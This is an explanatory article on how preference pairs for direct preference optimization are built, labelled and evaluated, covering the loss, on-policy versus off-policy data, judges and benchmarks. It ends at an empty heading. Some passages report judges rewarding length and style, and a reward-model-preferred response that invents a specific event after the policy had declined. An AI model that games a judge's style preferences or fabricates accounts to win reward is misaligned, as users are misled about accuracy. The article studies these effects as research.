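# How preference pair construction affects direct preference optimization

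## Preference pairs and how DPO learns from them

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model to favor answers that people, or other models, prefer. It learns from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one marked as better (the chosen response) and the other as worse (the rejected response). Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

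Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is an older way to train on preference pairs. Developers use the pairs to train a reward model that scores the quality of any response, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model toward high-scoring responses. DPO replaces both stages with a single round of training directly on the pairs. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF and post-training, Lambert recalls that the DPO paper came out in May 2023, but people didn't find data and settings that made the method work until about that autumn. Open models such as Olmo 3 (November 2025) and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 (December 2025) still use DPO or a mixture that contains it, though Lambert now thinks it can produce a solid model but not the best one. Lambert also thinks the choice of DPO variant matters far less than the base model and the data.

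### From a prompt to a pair

In one preference pair from a public dataset, a user asks whether the assistant is ready to play a game in which the two take turns continuing each other's sentences. The chosen response is "Sounds fun! I'm ready. Give me your first sentence." The rejected response is "I'm ready! Let's do it." followed by the same request in bold type. Both contain a smiling emoji. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reprint the pair with reward model scores of 13.7 for the chosen response and 13.0 for the rejected one, on a scale they adjusted for comparison.

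The builders of this dataset followed a typical recipe. They took prompts from an existing collection, and a generator (any model that writes responses for the pairs) answered each prompt five times with different random seeds. A reward model named ArmoRM scored the five answers. The builders kept the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and discarded the other three. In the sentence game, the rejected answer was therefore the worst of five, but it scored only 0.7 below the chosen one.

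The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a dataset used throughout this literature. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from the small Alpaca-7B to GPT-4, and collected one response from each. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. As *Helpful or Safe?* notes, a version widely used for DPO reduces the four scores to a single chosen-or-rejected label per prompt. Other researchers keep only the prompts and generate new responses, as was done for the sentence-game dataset.

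Those two uses of UltraFeedback differ in where the responses came from. The language model being trained is called the policy. An on-policy response is sampled from the policy itself or a very recent version of it, while an off-policy response comes from another model or a person. Cui and colleagues' original responses are off-policy for nearly any model trained on them today. The sentence-game responses came from Google's Gemma-2-9b-it, so they are on-policy when the model being trained is Gemma-2-9b-it and off-policy when it is a Llama model. As training changes the policy, samples from its starting point gradually become off-policy too.

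### The loss

DPO usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate given responses. The SFT model then plays two parts. One copy is the policy, which training changes. The other is the reference model, a frozen copy against which DPO measures the changes. For a single pair, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

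Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen ("winning") response and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one. The policy, with parameters $\theta$, assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to response $y$ after prompt $x$, and the reference model assigns the same response probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developer sets $\beta$, a positive constant. Training minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}[\ell]$, the average of $\ell$ over all pairs in the dataset.

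A model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for each token (a word or piece of a word) in turn, so the logarithm is a sum over tokens and comes out as a large negative number for any text of ordinary length. DPO works with differences between such sums. The log-ratio $h(y)$ is zero where the policy still agrees with the reference model, positive where training has made a response more likely, and negative where training has made it less likely. Multiplied by $\beta$, the log-ratio is the response's implicit reward:

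$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,h(y)$$

The term inside $\sigma$ is then the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, applying $\sigma$ to this difference gives the probability that the chosen response is preferred. Minimizing the loss therefore maximizes the probability of the recorded preferences, with the policy's log-ratios replacing a reward model's scores.

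### The gradient and its weight

The gradient gives the direction in which a training step moves the model:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training steps go against the gradient, so the minus sign in front cancels. The two terms in the second bracket then raise the log-probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one. The weight in front sets how strongly the pair affects the update. It is large when the policy's implicit rewards put the two responses in the wrong order and small when they already put them far apart in the right order. Lambert labels it "how wrong". The method needs this weight. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that a version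 without it could make the language model degenerate.

The same paper uses $\beta = 0.1$ by default. At that setting the weight behaves as follows.

| Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Difference in implicit reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| −6 | −11 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.62 |
| +20 | −30 | 5 | 0.007 |

At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and every pair has a weight of exactly 0.5. This holds even if the SFT model gives the rejected response a much higher probability than the chosen one, because the weight depends only on how the policy's probabilities have changed since the start of training. In the second row, the policy gives the chosen response about 7.4 times its probability under the reference model ($e^2$), and the rejected response about a twentieth ($e^{-3}$).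 Even after this change, the pair keeps three quarters of its initial weight. By the last row the weight is under 0.01, and the pair contributes almost nothing.

A smaller $\beta$ leaves the policy freer to move away from the reference model. Huang and colleagues ran DPO at $\beta = 0.01$, where log-ratios of +2 and −3 give a scaled difference of only 0.05 and a weight of about 0.49. At this setting, pairs continue to contribute to the policy's updates for much longer.

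In the third row of the table, both responses have become less likely, but the weight is the same as in the second row because it depends only on the difference between their implicit rewards. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) lists three ways to widen that difference: raise the probability of the chosen response, lower that of the rejected one, or lower both while lowering the rejected one more. The third happened with Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, which was trained with DPO on UltraFeedback pairs. Its average implicit reward on the evaluation pairs is −0.86 for chosen responses and −1.53 for rejected ones, so on average both kinds became less likely than they were under the reference model. The difference is 0.66, and the model ranks 74% of the pairs correctly. DPO can therefore succeed by its own measure while the good responses lose probability, which makes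 "training on good responses" a poor description of the method.

### Order without distance

The loss does not include quality scores. The sentence-game pair has scores of 13.7 and 13.0. In another pair that Huang and colleagues reprint from the same dataset, the prompt quotes a passage about Tabasco sauce and asks whether Tabasco and hot sauce are the same thing, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The chosen response answers 0 and explains that Tabasco is one brand of hot sauce, while the rejected response is just 1. Their scores are 10.3 and 3.4, a difference about ten times as large as in the sentence game. Both pairs still start with a weight of 0.5, and any later difference between their weights comes from changes in the policy's probabilities.

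Standard DPO ignores how strongly a labeler prefers one response to the other, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, regard as lost information. Labelers can often grade their preference, and some projects have had them use a scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". The paper's variant of DPO subtracts an offset inside $\sigma$ that grows with the difference in score, so a strongly preferred response needs a larger margin over the other. It beat standard DPO in tests on sentiment, toxicity and summarization, especially with few pairs. However, most experiments on pair construction use the standard loss or a close variant. With those losses, a developer who wants a large difference in quality to count for more has to do so through the data, by choosing which two responses to pair or which pairs to keep.

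The loss also does not record who wrote or labelled a response. Authorship matters only through the text, since a response from another model may contain words that the policy would hardly ever produce. Nor does the loss distinguish mislabelled pairs from correct ones. In a third pair from the same dataset, the prompt asks what Zulu soldiers are called, based on a film plot that does not contain the answer, and requests the words "No answer" in such a case. One response complied, but the reward model scored it 6.2 points below a wrong answer, so it became the rejected response. DPO will push the policy toward the wrong answer with the usual starting weight of 0.5. If other pairs teach the policy to admit when a text does not contain the answer, the weight of the faulty pair will rise.

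### Two kinds of margin

The word "margin" has two meanings in this field, and papers such as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) define both. The reward margin, which many papers call the explicit margin, is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. The scores come from an external reward model or a judge (a language model prompted to score or compare responses). This margin is 0.7 for the sentence game and 6.9 for the Tabasco question, and it stays fixed after labelling. The implicit reward margin, in the third column of the table above, is the difference between the two implicit rewards. It starts at zero for every pair and changes with every training step.

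Both margins differ from the quality gap, which is the true difference in quality between the two responses. The reward margin estimates that gap, and for the Zulu question it has the wrong sign. The policy's own probabilities were a better guide there. Huang and colleagues computed an implicit margin of −5.5 for the pair, in favour of the correct response. DPO's definition always gives a margin of zero before training, so they used the average log-probability per token instead. Papers that select data by "implicit margin" often make a similar substitution, so their figures are not always comparable.

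### How the experiments score the trained models

To compare two ways of building pairs, researchers train the same model on each and run both results through benchmarks. Four benchmarks recur.

AlpacaEval 2 measures chat quality on 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answer with a baseline answer that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote, and the score is the model's win rate. Surface features such as length and lists affect this kind of judgment, as does content. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of length by changing the baseline model's prompt. The model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. To correct for length, the paper fits a statistical model of the judge's verdicts, with separate terms for the model,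 the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and then sets the length term to zero. After this correction, the same two prompts gave 41.9% and 51.6%. Most later papers report this length-controlled win rate. It does not correct for lists, tone or formatting, so preference pairs that teach a model a style the judge favors can still raise the score without making the answers more accurate.

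The other three benchmarks need no judge:

- IFEval, from Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, has 541 prompts with instructions of 25 types that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas.
- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, has 8,500 grade-school maths problems of two to eight steps, 1,000 of them reserved for testing. The score is the share of correct final answers.
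- MMLU, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

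## Responses from the model being trained and from other models

The DPO loss does not depend on where a response came from, but changing the source can raise or lower the trained model's win rate by several points. One reason is that models make different mistakes. Suppose a policy tends to skip a step in long calculations. If it samples its own responses, some of the rejected ones will contain this error, and training will make the error less likely. A rejected response from an old 7B model may instead contain a garbled sentence that the policy would almost never write, and making that sentence even less likely changes little. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) lists this as a weakness of fixed preference datasets, which can miss failures that appear only in the model's own responses.

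The chosen response raises a different problem. The policy can obviously produce its own best sample, but if the policy is weak, the best of five attempts may still be poor. A stronger model can supply a better answer, perhaps in words that the policy finds very unlikely. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, put numbers on this trade-off. They scored each response's quality with a reward model, and its fit to the policy with a consistency weight:

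$$w=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p_t(y_t)}{\sum_{v}p_t(v)^2}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $p_t(v)$ is the probability that the policy gives to token $v$ at position $t$, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The numerator is the policy's probability for $y_t$, the token that appears at position $t$ in the response. The denominator, a sum over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, is the average probability that the policy gives to a token it samples. The policy's own text therefore gets a weight close to 1. With Gemma-2-9b-it as the policy, its own responses had a weight of 0.91 and an average reward of 0.147. Responses from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had a higher reward, 0.151, but a weight of only 0.54.

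*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) describes the hope that training on a few pairs of accurate and inaccurate responses will make accurate responses more likely in general. The loss does not guarantee this. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves that a training step leaves a response's probability unchanged if the response is absent from the data, but the proof assumes that each response's value is adjusted separately, as if the model were a lookup table. A real network computes all its probabilities from the same parameters, so an update on one text also changes the probabilities of similar texts. This effect is probably most useful when the training text resembles what the policy writes in use. When the two responses in a pair come from different sources, the policy may also learn the differences in style between them.

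### Does the gradient vanish for unlikely responses?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P2-DPO*, argue that DPO cannot learn from a chosen response that the reference model would never produce. They study vision-language models that describe things that are not in the image, and they use this argument to motivate a method in which the model generates both responses itself. They reason that as the reference probability approaches zero, the implicit reward of the chosen response, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, goes to infinity. The pair then appears to be in the right order already, and its weight in the gradient falls to zero, which would mean that the most informative pairs have no effect.

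At the start of training, the numerator and denominator are equal for every response, so the denominator can't shrink while the numerator stays fixed, as this reasoning assumes. For example, if the SFT model gives a chosen response of 200 tokens a typical probability of 0.1 per token, the response's log-probability is about −460 under both models, and the pair still starts with the usual weight of 0.5. The ratio would be undefined if the probability were zero, but the softmax function at a language model's output gives every token a positive probability.

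The rest of the gradient does not vanish either. The softmax turns each token's score, called a logit, into a probability $p$, and the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to that token's logit is $1-p$. This derivative is 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01. Unlikely text therefore has a larger gradient at the output layer than likely text.

The argument is partly right later in training, when the weight can shrink. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the 200-token chosen response from −460 to −420 and lowers the rejected response's by 10. At $\beta = 0.1$, the difference in implicit reward is now 5 and the weight is 0.007. The loss on this pair is close to zero, even though the policy still has almost no chance of generating the chosen response.

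Zhang and colleagues also point to the penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference model. This penalty limits where training can end up, but it doesn't stop the pair from moving the model. The ideal policy under DPO's objective multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies a response's odds against another by about 22,000, which is far too little to make the model regularly produce text with a log-probability of −460. This limit fits the view in *Large Language Model Post-Training* that preference optimization mostly reweights behavior the model already has.

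### Both responses from the same source

In 2024 several papers favored on-policy pairs, including *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, by Tajwar, Singh and colleagues. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) credits that paper with showing, through extensive experiments and theory, that methods with on-policy sampling are generally preferable. Li and Khashabi object that the controlled setting used by Tajwar, Singh and colleagues differed from the way developers align real models. They also list studies from the same year in which on-policy training gained little or did worse. Some of those studies changed the training algorithm along with the data, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of the data alone.

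Two groups kept DPO fixed and changed which models wrote the responses. Wang and colleagues generated five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt with either the model being trained or Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then used the reward model ArmoRM to pick the best and the worst. Li and Khashabi compared responses from the model being trained with responses from UltraFeedback's pool of older models. They labeled both sets with the same reward model and used the same number of pairs from each source. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

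| Experiment | Policy | Before DPO | Both off-policy | Both on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma-2-9b-it | 47.9 | 65.8 | 68.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.6 | 46.9 | 48.1 |
| Li and Khashabi | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.4 | 27.9 | 27.3 |
| Li and Khashabi | Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 8.5 | 14.2 | 15.2 |

All four policies date from 2024 and have at most nine billion parameters. In these runs, the source of the responses mattered less than whether the model received DPO training at all. The choice among off-policy generators can matter more. When Wang and colleagues replaced Qwen with Athene-70B, Gemma's score fell to 57.2, while Llama-3.3-70B gave 65.9. That 8.7-point gap is over three times the gap between Qwen's data and Gemma's own. For a Mistral 7B model with little training beyond SFT, however, they found that pairs from Qwen clearly beat the model's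 own.

The averages combine tasks with different results. Li and Khashabi split the AlpacaEval 2 prompts by category for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On-policy pairs were better by 5.7 points on mathematics and 7.0 on coding, but worse by 2.9 on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. Answer length did not explain the pattern. Perhaps a model can learn to calculate by comparing its own right and wrong attempts, but benefits from other writers' answers when many different answers could be good. Each category contains only some of the 805 prompts, so these figures are less certain than the overall scores.

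### Another model's response over the policy's own

A developer with access to a stronger model might mark that model's response as chosen and the policy's own as rejected. Pan and colleagues tested this method on Tulu-3-8B-SFT, using a fixed set of high-quality chosen responses and sampling the rejected ones from the current policy. With UltraFeedback prompts, DPO raised the win rate from 12.7 to 37.6. Ordinary SFT on the same chosen responses reached 35.8, so the rejected responses added less than two points. With prompts from Open Assistant 2, another public dataset, DPO scored 19.0 and SFT 18.7.

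The near-tie arises because the push against rejected responses sampled from the model cancels out on average as long as the pairs have similar weights, leaving imitation of the chosen responses. It cancels because the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one, which makes the gradient of the log-probability average to zero over a model's own samples.

The same way of constructing pairs made speech synthesis worse. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* used human recordings as chosen responses and samples from the speech model CosyVoice as rejected ones. The word error rate, measured on a transcript of the generated speech, rose from 3.87% before training to 4.59% after DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, and to 29.78% at $\beta = 0.01$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the recordings' log-probability fell by an average of 0.348 per token, and none of the recordings checked became more likely.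 Almost all of the model's original outputs also became less likely, so the gradient had not vanished for this unfamiliar speech but had moved the model away from both kinds of response.

Response quality may partly explain why this way of building pairs helped in one case and hurt in the other. Converting the recordings into the model's own speech tokens removed most of their advantage in intelligibility, so the chosen responses were hardly more intelligible than the rejected ones. The experiment also kept using rejected samples from the starting model for two epochs, and the cancellation described above weakens as the policy moves away from its old samples. The loss also mattered. Two alternative losses, APO-zero and NCA, score the chosen and rejected responses separately and gave error rates between 3.67% and 3.77% on the same supervision.

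### Mixing the two sources across the dataset

Pan and colleagues also started from off-policy UltraFeedback pairs and added on-policy responses to 10% or 20% of them. For each selected prompt, the SFT model generated eight responses and a reward model picked the best. If that response scored higher than the original chosen response, it became the new chosen response and the original chosen response became the rejected one. Otherwise, it replaced the original rejected response. Each altered pair therefore contained one on-policy and one off-policy response.

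They repeated the experiment at two levels of chosen quality, with average reward scores of −0.93 and −4.18.

| Average score of chosen responses | On-policy share | Length-controlled win rate | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.93 | 0% | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| −0.93 | 10% | 39.4 | 63.2 | 76.7 | 56.7 | 82.2 |
| −0.93 | 20% | 39.2 | 63.4 | 76.2 | 56.4 | 81.9 |
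| −4.18 | 0% | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| −4.18 | 10% | 27.7 | 61.3 | 76.3 | 56.2 | 80.0 |
| −4.18 | 20% | 27.4 | 61.5 | 76.5 | 56.2 | 79.6 |

A 10% share raised the win rate by 4.9 points when the chosen responses were good and by 1.9 points when they were poor. With good chosen responses, it also raised the grade-school maths score by 1.4 points. Increasing the share to 20% brought no further gain in either case. In the dataset with good chosen responses, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.9 points.

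Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data increases the benefit of a good dataset but cannot make up for a bad one. Their comparison has two weaknesses. The 25.8 baseline's results on all five benchmarks match those of another of their runs, in which the chosen responses had an average score of −4.90. Their run with chosen responses at −4.18 reached 26.7, and using that run as the baseline would reduce the gain from 1.9 points to 1.0. It is also unclear how much the chosen responses changed, because the main text describes the new responses as rejected ones, but the algorithm makes a new response the chosen one if it outscores the original. Some of the improvement could therefore come from better chosen responses, regardless of which model wrote them.

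Li and Khashabi got their best results from a more even mixture, with half of the data from each source and the total number of pairs kept the same. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 29.4 with the mixture, compared with 27.9 with off-policy data and 27.3 with on-policy data. Tulu-3-8B-SFT gained more, scoring 20.6 compared with 14.2 and 15.2. The mixture also did best with prompts and responses from a second dataset, HelpSteer2, and 50:50 did better than the other ratios they tried.

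One possible explanation is variety. A single model's responses often begin alike, while UltraFeedback's come from many models. Li and Khashabi tried to get the same benefit from the Llama policy alone. Sampling more randomly, at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3, gave win rates between 26.2 and 26.9. Prompting the model to write different responses gave 21.4. The reward model scored these varied responses well below those in the mixture, so the added variety lowered quality too much to help.

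### Mixing within a response, and weighting the pairs

In InCo-DPO, a method from Wang and colleagues, a stronger model writes the first few tokens of a response and the policy writes the rest. The policy writes five continuations, and a reward model picks the best and the worst. Prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens worked best. In one example, the policy declined to answer a request for a specific event, but after the prefix "A few years ago" it described one in detail. The reward model scored the second response higher, but that response is better only if the user did not need a true account.

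When Qwen wrote the prefixes, Gemma's responses kept a consistency weight of 0.90 while their average reward rose to 0.150, nearly Qwen's level. The trained model scored 71.9, compared with 68.4 for on-policy pairs and 65.8 for off-policy pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 50.6, compared with 48.1 for on-policy pairs and 46.9 for off-policy pairs. The advantage held when Athene-70B was the helper, with a score of 70.1, even though complete responses from Athene had done badly. Some of the gain may come from tuning, because Wang and colleagues searched for a good learning rate and prefix length for InCo-DPO but took the on-policy settings from earlier work.

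*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* adapted the idea to speech. It used much longer prefixes, 40% to 80% of the expert's tokens, and added a second phase of training on complete expert speech. This could recover some of the performance lost by training directly on expert speech, but it did not consistently beat the original, untrained model.

An older method, weighted preference optimization (WPO), leaves the text unchanged and adjusts how much each pair counts. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues proposed it in 2024. WPO multiplies the DPO loss by the consistency weight defined above, so pairs that resemble the policy's own writing count almost fully and pairs with less familiar wording count less. According to Wang and colleagues, the original WPO experiments got better results from combining on-policy and off-policy responses than from using on-policy responses alone.

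Later results are mixed. Wang and colleagues added one Qwen response to four of the policy's own for each prompt, then trained with WPO. Gemma reached 72.3, better than with DPO on purely on-policy pairs, but Llama-3 scored only 36.1, far below its 48.1 with on-policy DPO. On InCo-DPO data, Llama-3 scored 37.4 with WPO and 50.6 with ordinary DPO, which points to the weighted loss as the cause of its low scores. Wang and colleagues suspect that this loss made Llama-3 forget earlier training. For Gemma, however, the weighting helped most on data with a low consistency weight, as it should. Gemma's rewrites of complete Qwen answers in its own words had a weight of only 0.68, and training on them gave 68.4 with DPO and 75.7 with WPO. In the speech study, WPO's error rates were about as bad as DPO's, at 4.81% and 25.57% for the two values of $\beta$.

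### Why on-policy pairs help some models and hurt others

Sun and colleagues looked for a rule that would predict which source a given model needs. Their off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback. For the on-policy pairs, each policy wrote two responses to the same prompts. A small preference model, PairRM, labelled both sets. The first round of training gave these length-controlled win rates:

| Policy | Before DPO | Off-policy pairs | On-policy pairs | Boundary score |
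|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 0.62 |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT only) | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 0.40 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 0.35 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.22 |

Llama-3 gained 9.45 points from its own (on-policy) responses and 3.14 from UltraFeedback's, the threefold advantage that Sun and colleagues report. Zephyr gained 5.58 points from its own responses and 12.65 from UltraFeedback's, so on-policy pairs were only about 0.4 times as effective. On-policy training made the other three models worse than before. Pythia got worse with either source, but its win rates were only 1% to 2%, so we can learn little from its results.

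Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. In the preference injection stage, the model has learned too little about the labeler's preferences and its own samples rarely include a good response, so it needs diverse pairs from other sources. In the preference fine-tuning stage, the model already writes fairly good responses and gains more from high-quality responses, including its own. Zephyr appeared to move from the first stage to the second during the experiment. After one round of off-policy training, a second off-policy round added only 3.0 points, while an on-policy round raised its score by 12.5 points to 33.3.

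Llama-3 reached 44.5 after two on-policy rounds but 40.6 when the first was off-policy, so starting off-policy isn't always better. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why repeated on-policy rounds can work. With a large enough batch, each update produces a policy whose samples better cover the responses it needs to learn from, so the next update has a smaller error.

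To separate the effects of quality and authorship, Sun and colleagues trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These responses were better on average than UltraFeedback's but more alike within each pair. Training on them first added 5.4 points, about as much as training on Zephyr's own responses and far less than the 12.7 from UltraFeedback. Training on them after a round of UltraFeedback added 8.6 points, while further training on UltraFeedback added 3.0. So another model's text can have much the same effect as on-policy text if it has similar properties. It is less certain that diversity is the property that matters in the early stage, because Sun and colleagues measure it as the difference in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses, which reflects how far apart the responses in a pair are rather than how varied the dataset is.

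Sun and colleagues' boundary test estimates a model's stage before training. For each of 2,000 prompts, it takes two responses from the policy and two from the off-policy dataset, and PairRM compares each policy response with each off-policy response. If the off-policy responses win more often, Sun and colleagues recommend off-policy data; otherwise they recommend on-policy data. The boundary score in the table is the share of comparisons that the policy's own responses won. The paper's caption gives the opposite fraction, but only this reading fits the stages the paper assigns. Sun and colleagues put the test's overhead at 3.2% of one training epoch.

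The test picked the better source for all five starting models, but it failed for Zephyr after a round of on-policy training. The score of 0.58 indicated that more on-policy data would be better, but off-policy data added 8.5 points and on-policy data added 5.5. Sun and colleagues attribute the error to the low quality of Zephyr's own responses, which GPT-4 Turbo rated above the off-policy ones only 46% of the time. PairRM had rated Zephyr's responses as the better ones overall.

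Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a policy's stage also depends on the alternative data, so the same policy can be in one stage relative to one off-policy dataset and in the other stage relative to another. This makes the test harder to trust when the alternative responses come from a much stronger model than those in UltraFeedback. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B's responses earned higher rewards than Gemma's, so a comparison by quality would probably have favored Qwen's data. Gemma nevertheless did better with its own responses, scoring 68.4 compared with 65.8. The boundary test measures which responses the labeler prefers, not how likely the policy is to write them.

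## Labelling pairs with people, judges, reward models and rules

Once a prompt has two responses, a labeller chooses which one DPO will train the model to favor. The labeller can be a person, a judge, a reward model or a fixed rule based on where the responses came from. Labellers can disagree, as PairRM and GPT-4 Turbo did over Zephyr's responses.

| Labeller | Input | Output | Cost | Typical error |
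|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Prompt and two responses | A choice, sometimes with its strength | Paid reading time for every pair | People disagree, or miss factual mistakes |
| Judge scoring each response | Prompt and one response | A score, such as 0 to 9 | One call per response | Equal scores; bias toward length or style |
| Judge comparing two responses | Prompt and both responses | A choice or two scores | One call per pair, or two with the order swapped | Bias toward one position |
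| Reward model | Prompt and one response | A number | One pass per response, with no text to write | Poor scores for unfamiliar kinds of text |
| Rule | The models or prompts behind the responses | A choice | No labelling step | The "better" source writes the worse response |

Scoring four responses to a prompt one at a time takes four judge calls. Comparing every pair takes six, or twelve if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

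### The UltraFeedback procedure

Many later datasets adapt the procedure that Cui and colleagues used for UltraFeedback:

1. They collected prompts meant to test different abilities, including 20,000 from shared ChatGPT conversations and some with false premises.
2. They gave each of the four models answering a prompt a randomly chosen principle, such as an instruction to be honest, to make the responses more varied.
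3. They showed GPT-4 the prompt and all four responses together, with a written description of what each score meant. GPT-4 judged each of the four qualities, from instruction-following to helpfulness, separately and gave reasons for its scores.
4. In a separate step, GPT-4 wrote a critique of each response and gave it one overall rating.
5. To rank the responses, they averaged the four separate scores. Four responses allow up to six pairs, and the full dataset has 340,025.

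A reward model trained with the four-part scores agreed with human choices 71.0% of the time across four datasets, compared with 69.9% for one trained with the overall ratings. GPT-4 saw four responses together when giving the four-part scores but only one when giving the overall ratings, so the difference may not be due to the type of score alone.

### Scoring one response or comparing two

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, got better results with a simpler judge prompt. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct label responses to the same prompts in six ways, then trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT with DPO on equal numbers of pairs from each. The model averaged 34.0 on five benchmarks before DPO. It reached 43.5 when the judge scored each response alone with a short prompt, and 41.5 when the judge scored two responses together. Asking for explanations in the two-response setting gave 41.8. The most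 elaborate prompt, with explanations and guidelines written for each task, gave 40.3.

Averaging five randomly sampled scores for each response didn't help either. It did 1.9 points worse than using the judge's single most likely score.

He and colleagues suspect that showing the judge two responses at once overloads its context, and that detailed checklists make it assess quality more narrowly. They tested guidelines only with two responses in view, so their results don't prove that UltraFeedback's written standards were a mistake. Guidelines may still help a judge that scores one response at a time.

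### Labels fixed by how the responses were made

A developer can skip the labelling step by arranging for one response to be better from the start. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, built a model called ALMoST this way. Their rule was that a larger model with more and better example conversations in its prompt gives a better answer. Five versions of LLaMA answered each of about 10,000 prompts. The top-ranked version had 30 billion parameters and three carefully written examples, and the lowest-ranked had 7 billion and one example. (Later DPO experiments tested model size as a label.)

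Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is often wrong, because a strong model can produce a poor sample. To reduce these errors, they discarded responses with phrases such as "I don't know", checked lengths, and kept a pair only if a reward model trained on Stack Exchange data agreed with the rule. This left 13,000 pairs. The method therefore still relied on a trained labeller, and the filter on "I don't know" could throw away honest answers.

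*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) generates both responses in a pair with the same model but different prompts. The prompts are almost identical, except that the first asks for, say, a harmless response and the second for a harmful one. RLCD automatically labels the response to the first prompt as chosen. The similar wording makes the responses less likely to differ in unrelated ways.

Generating two responses from contrasting prompts can make it easier to choose the better one. In one conversation, a user wanted to make a damaging claim about someone. Two responses sampled from LLaMA-7B without contrasting prompts both helped the user, yet the same model, acting as judge, gave one a 58% chance of being better. With contrasting prompts, one response warned the user against the idea and the other encouraged it.

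Human raters compared models trained on RLCD's pairs with models trained on judge-labelled pairs, using a scale where the two ratings sum to 9. When LLaMA-7B made the pairs, RLCD averaged 5.88 for helpfulness and the other method averaged 3.12. When the larger LLaMA-30B wrote and judged the responses, RLCD's advantage in helpfulness disappeared, with averages of 4.51 and 4.49.

ALMoST and RLCD used their pairs to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, so they are only indirect evidence about DPO. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) applied contrasting prompts to DPO. According to the paper, the positive prompt does not always produce the better response, so the model also scores its own responses as a check.

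### How often labellers agree

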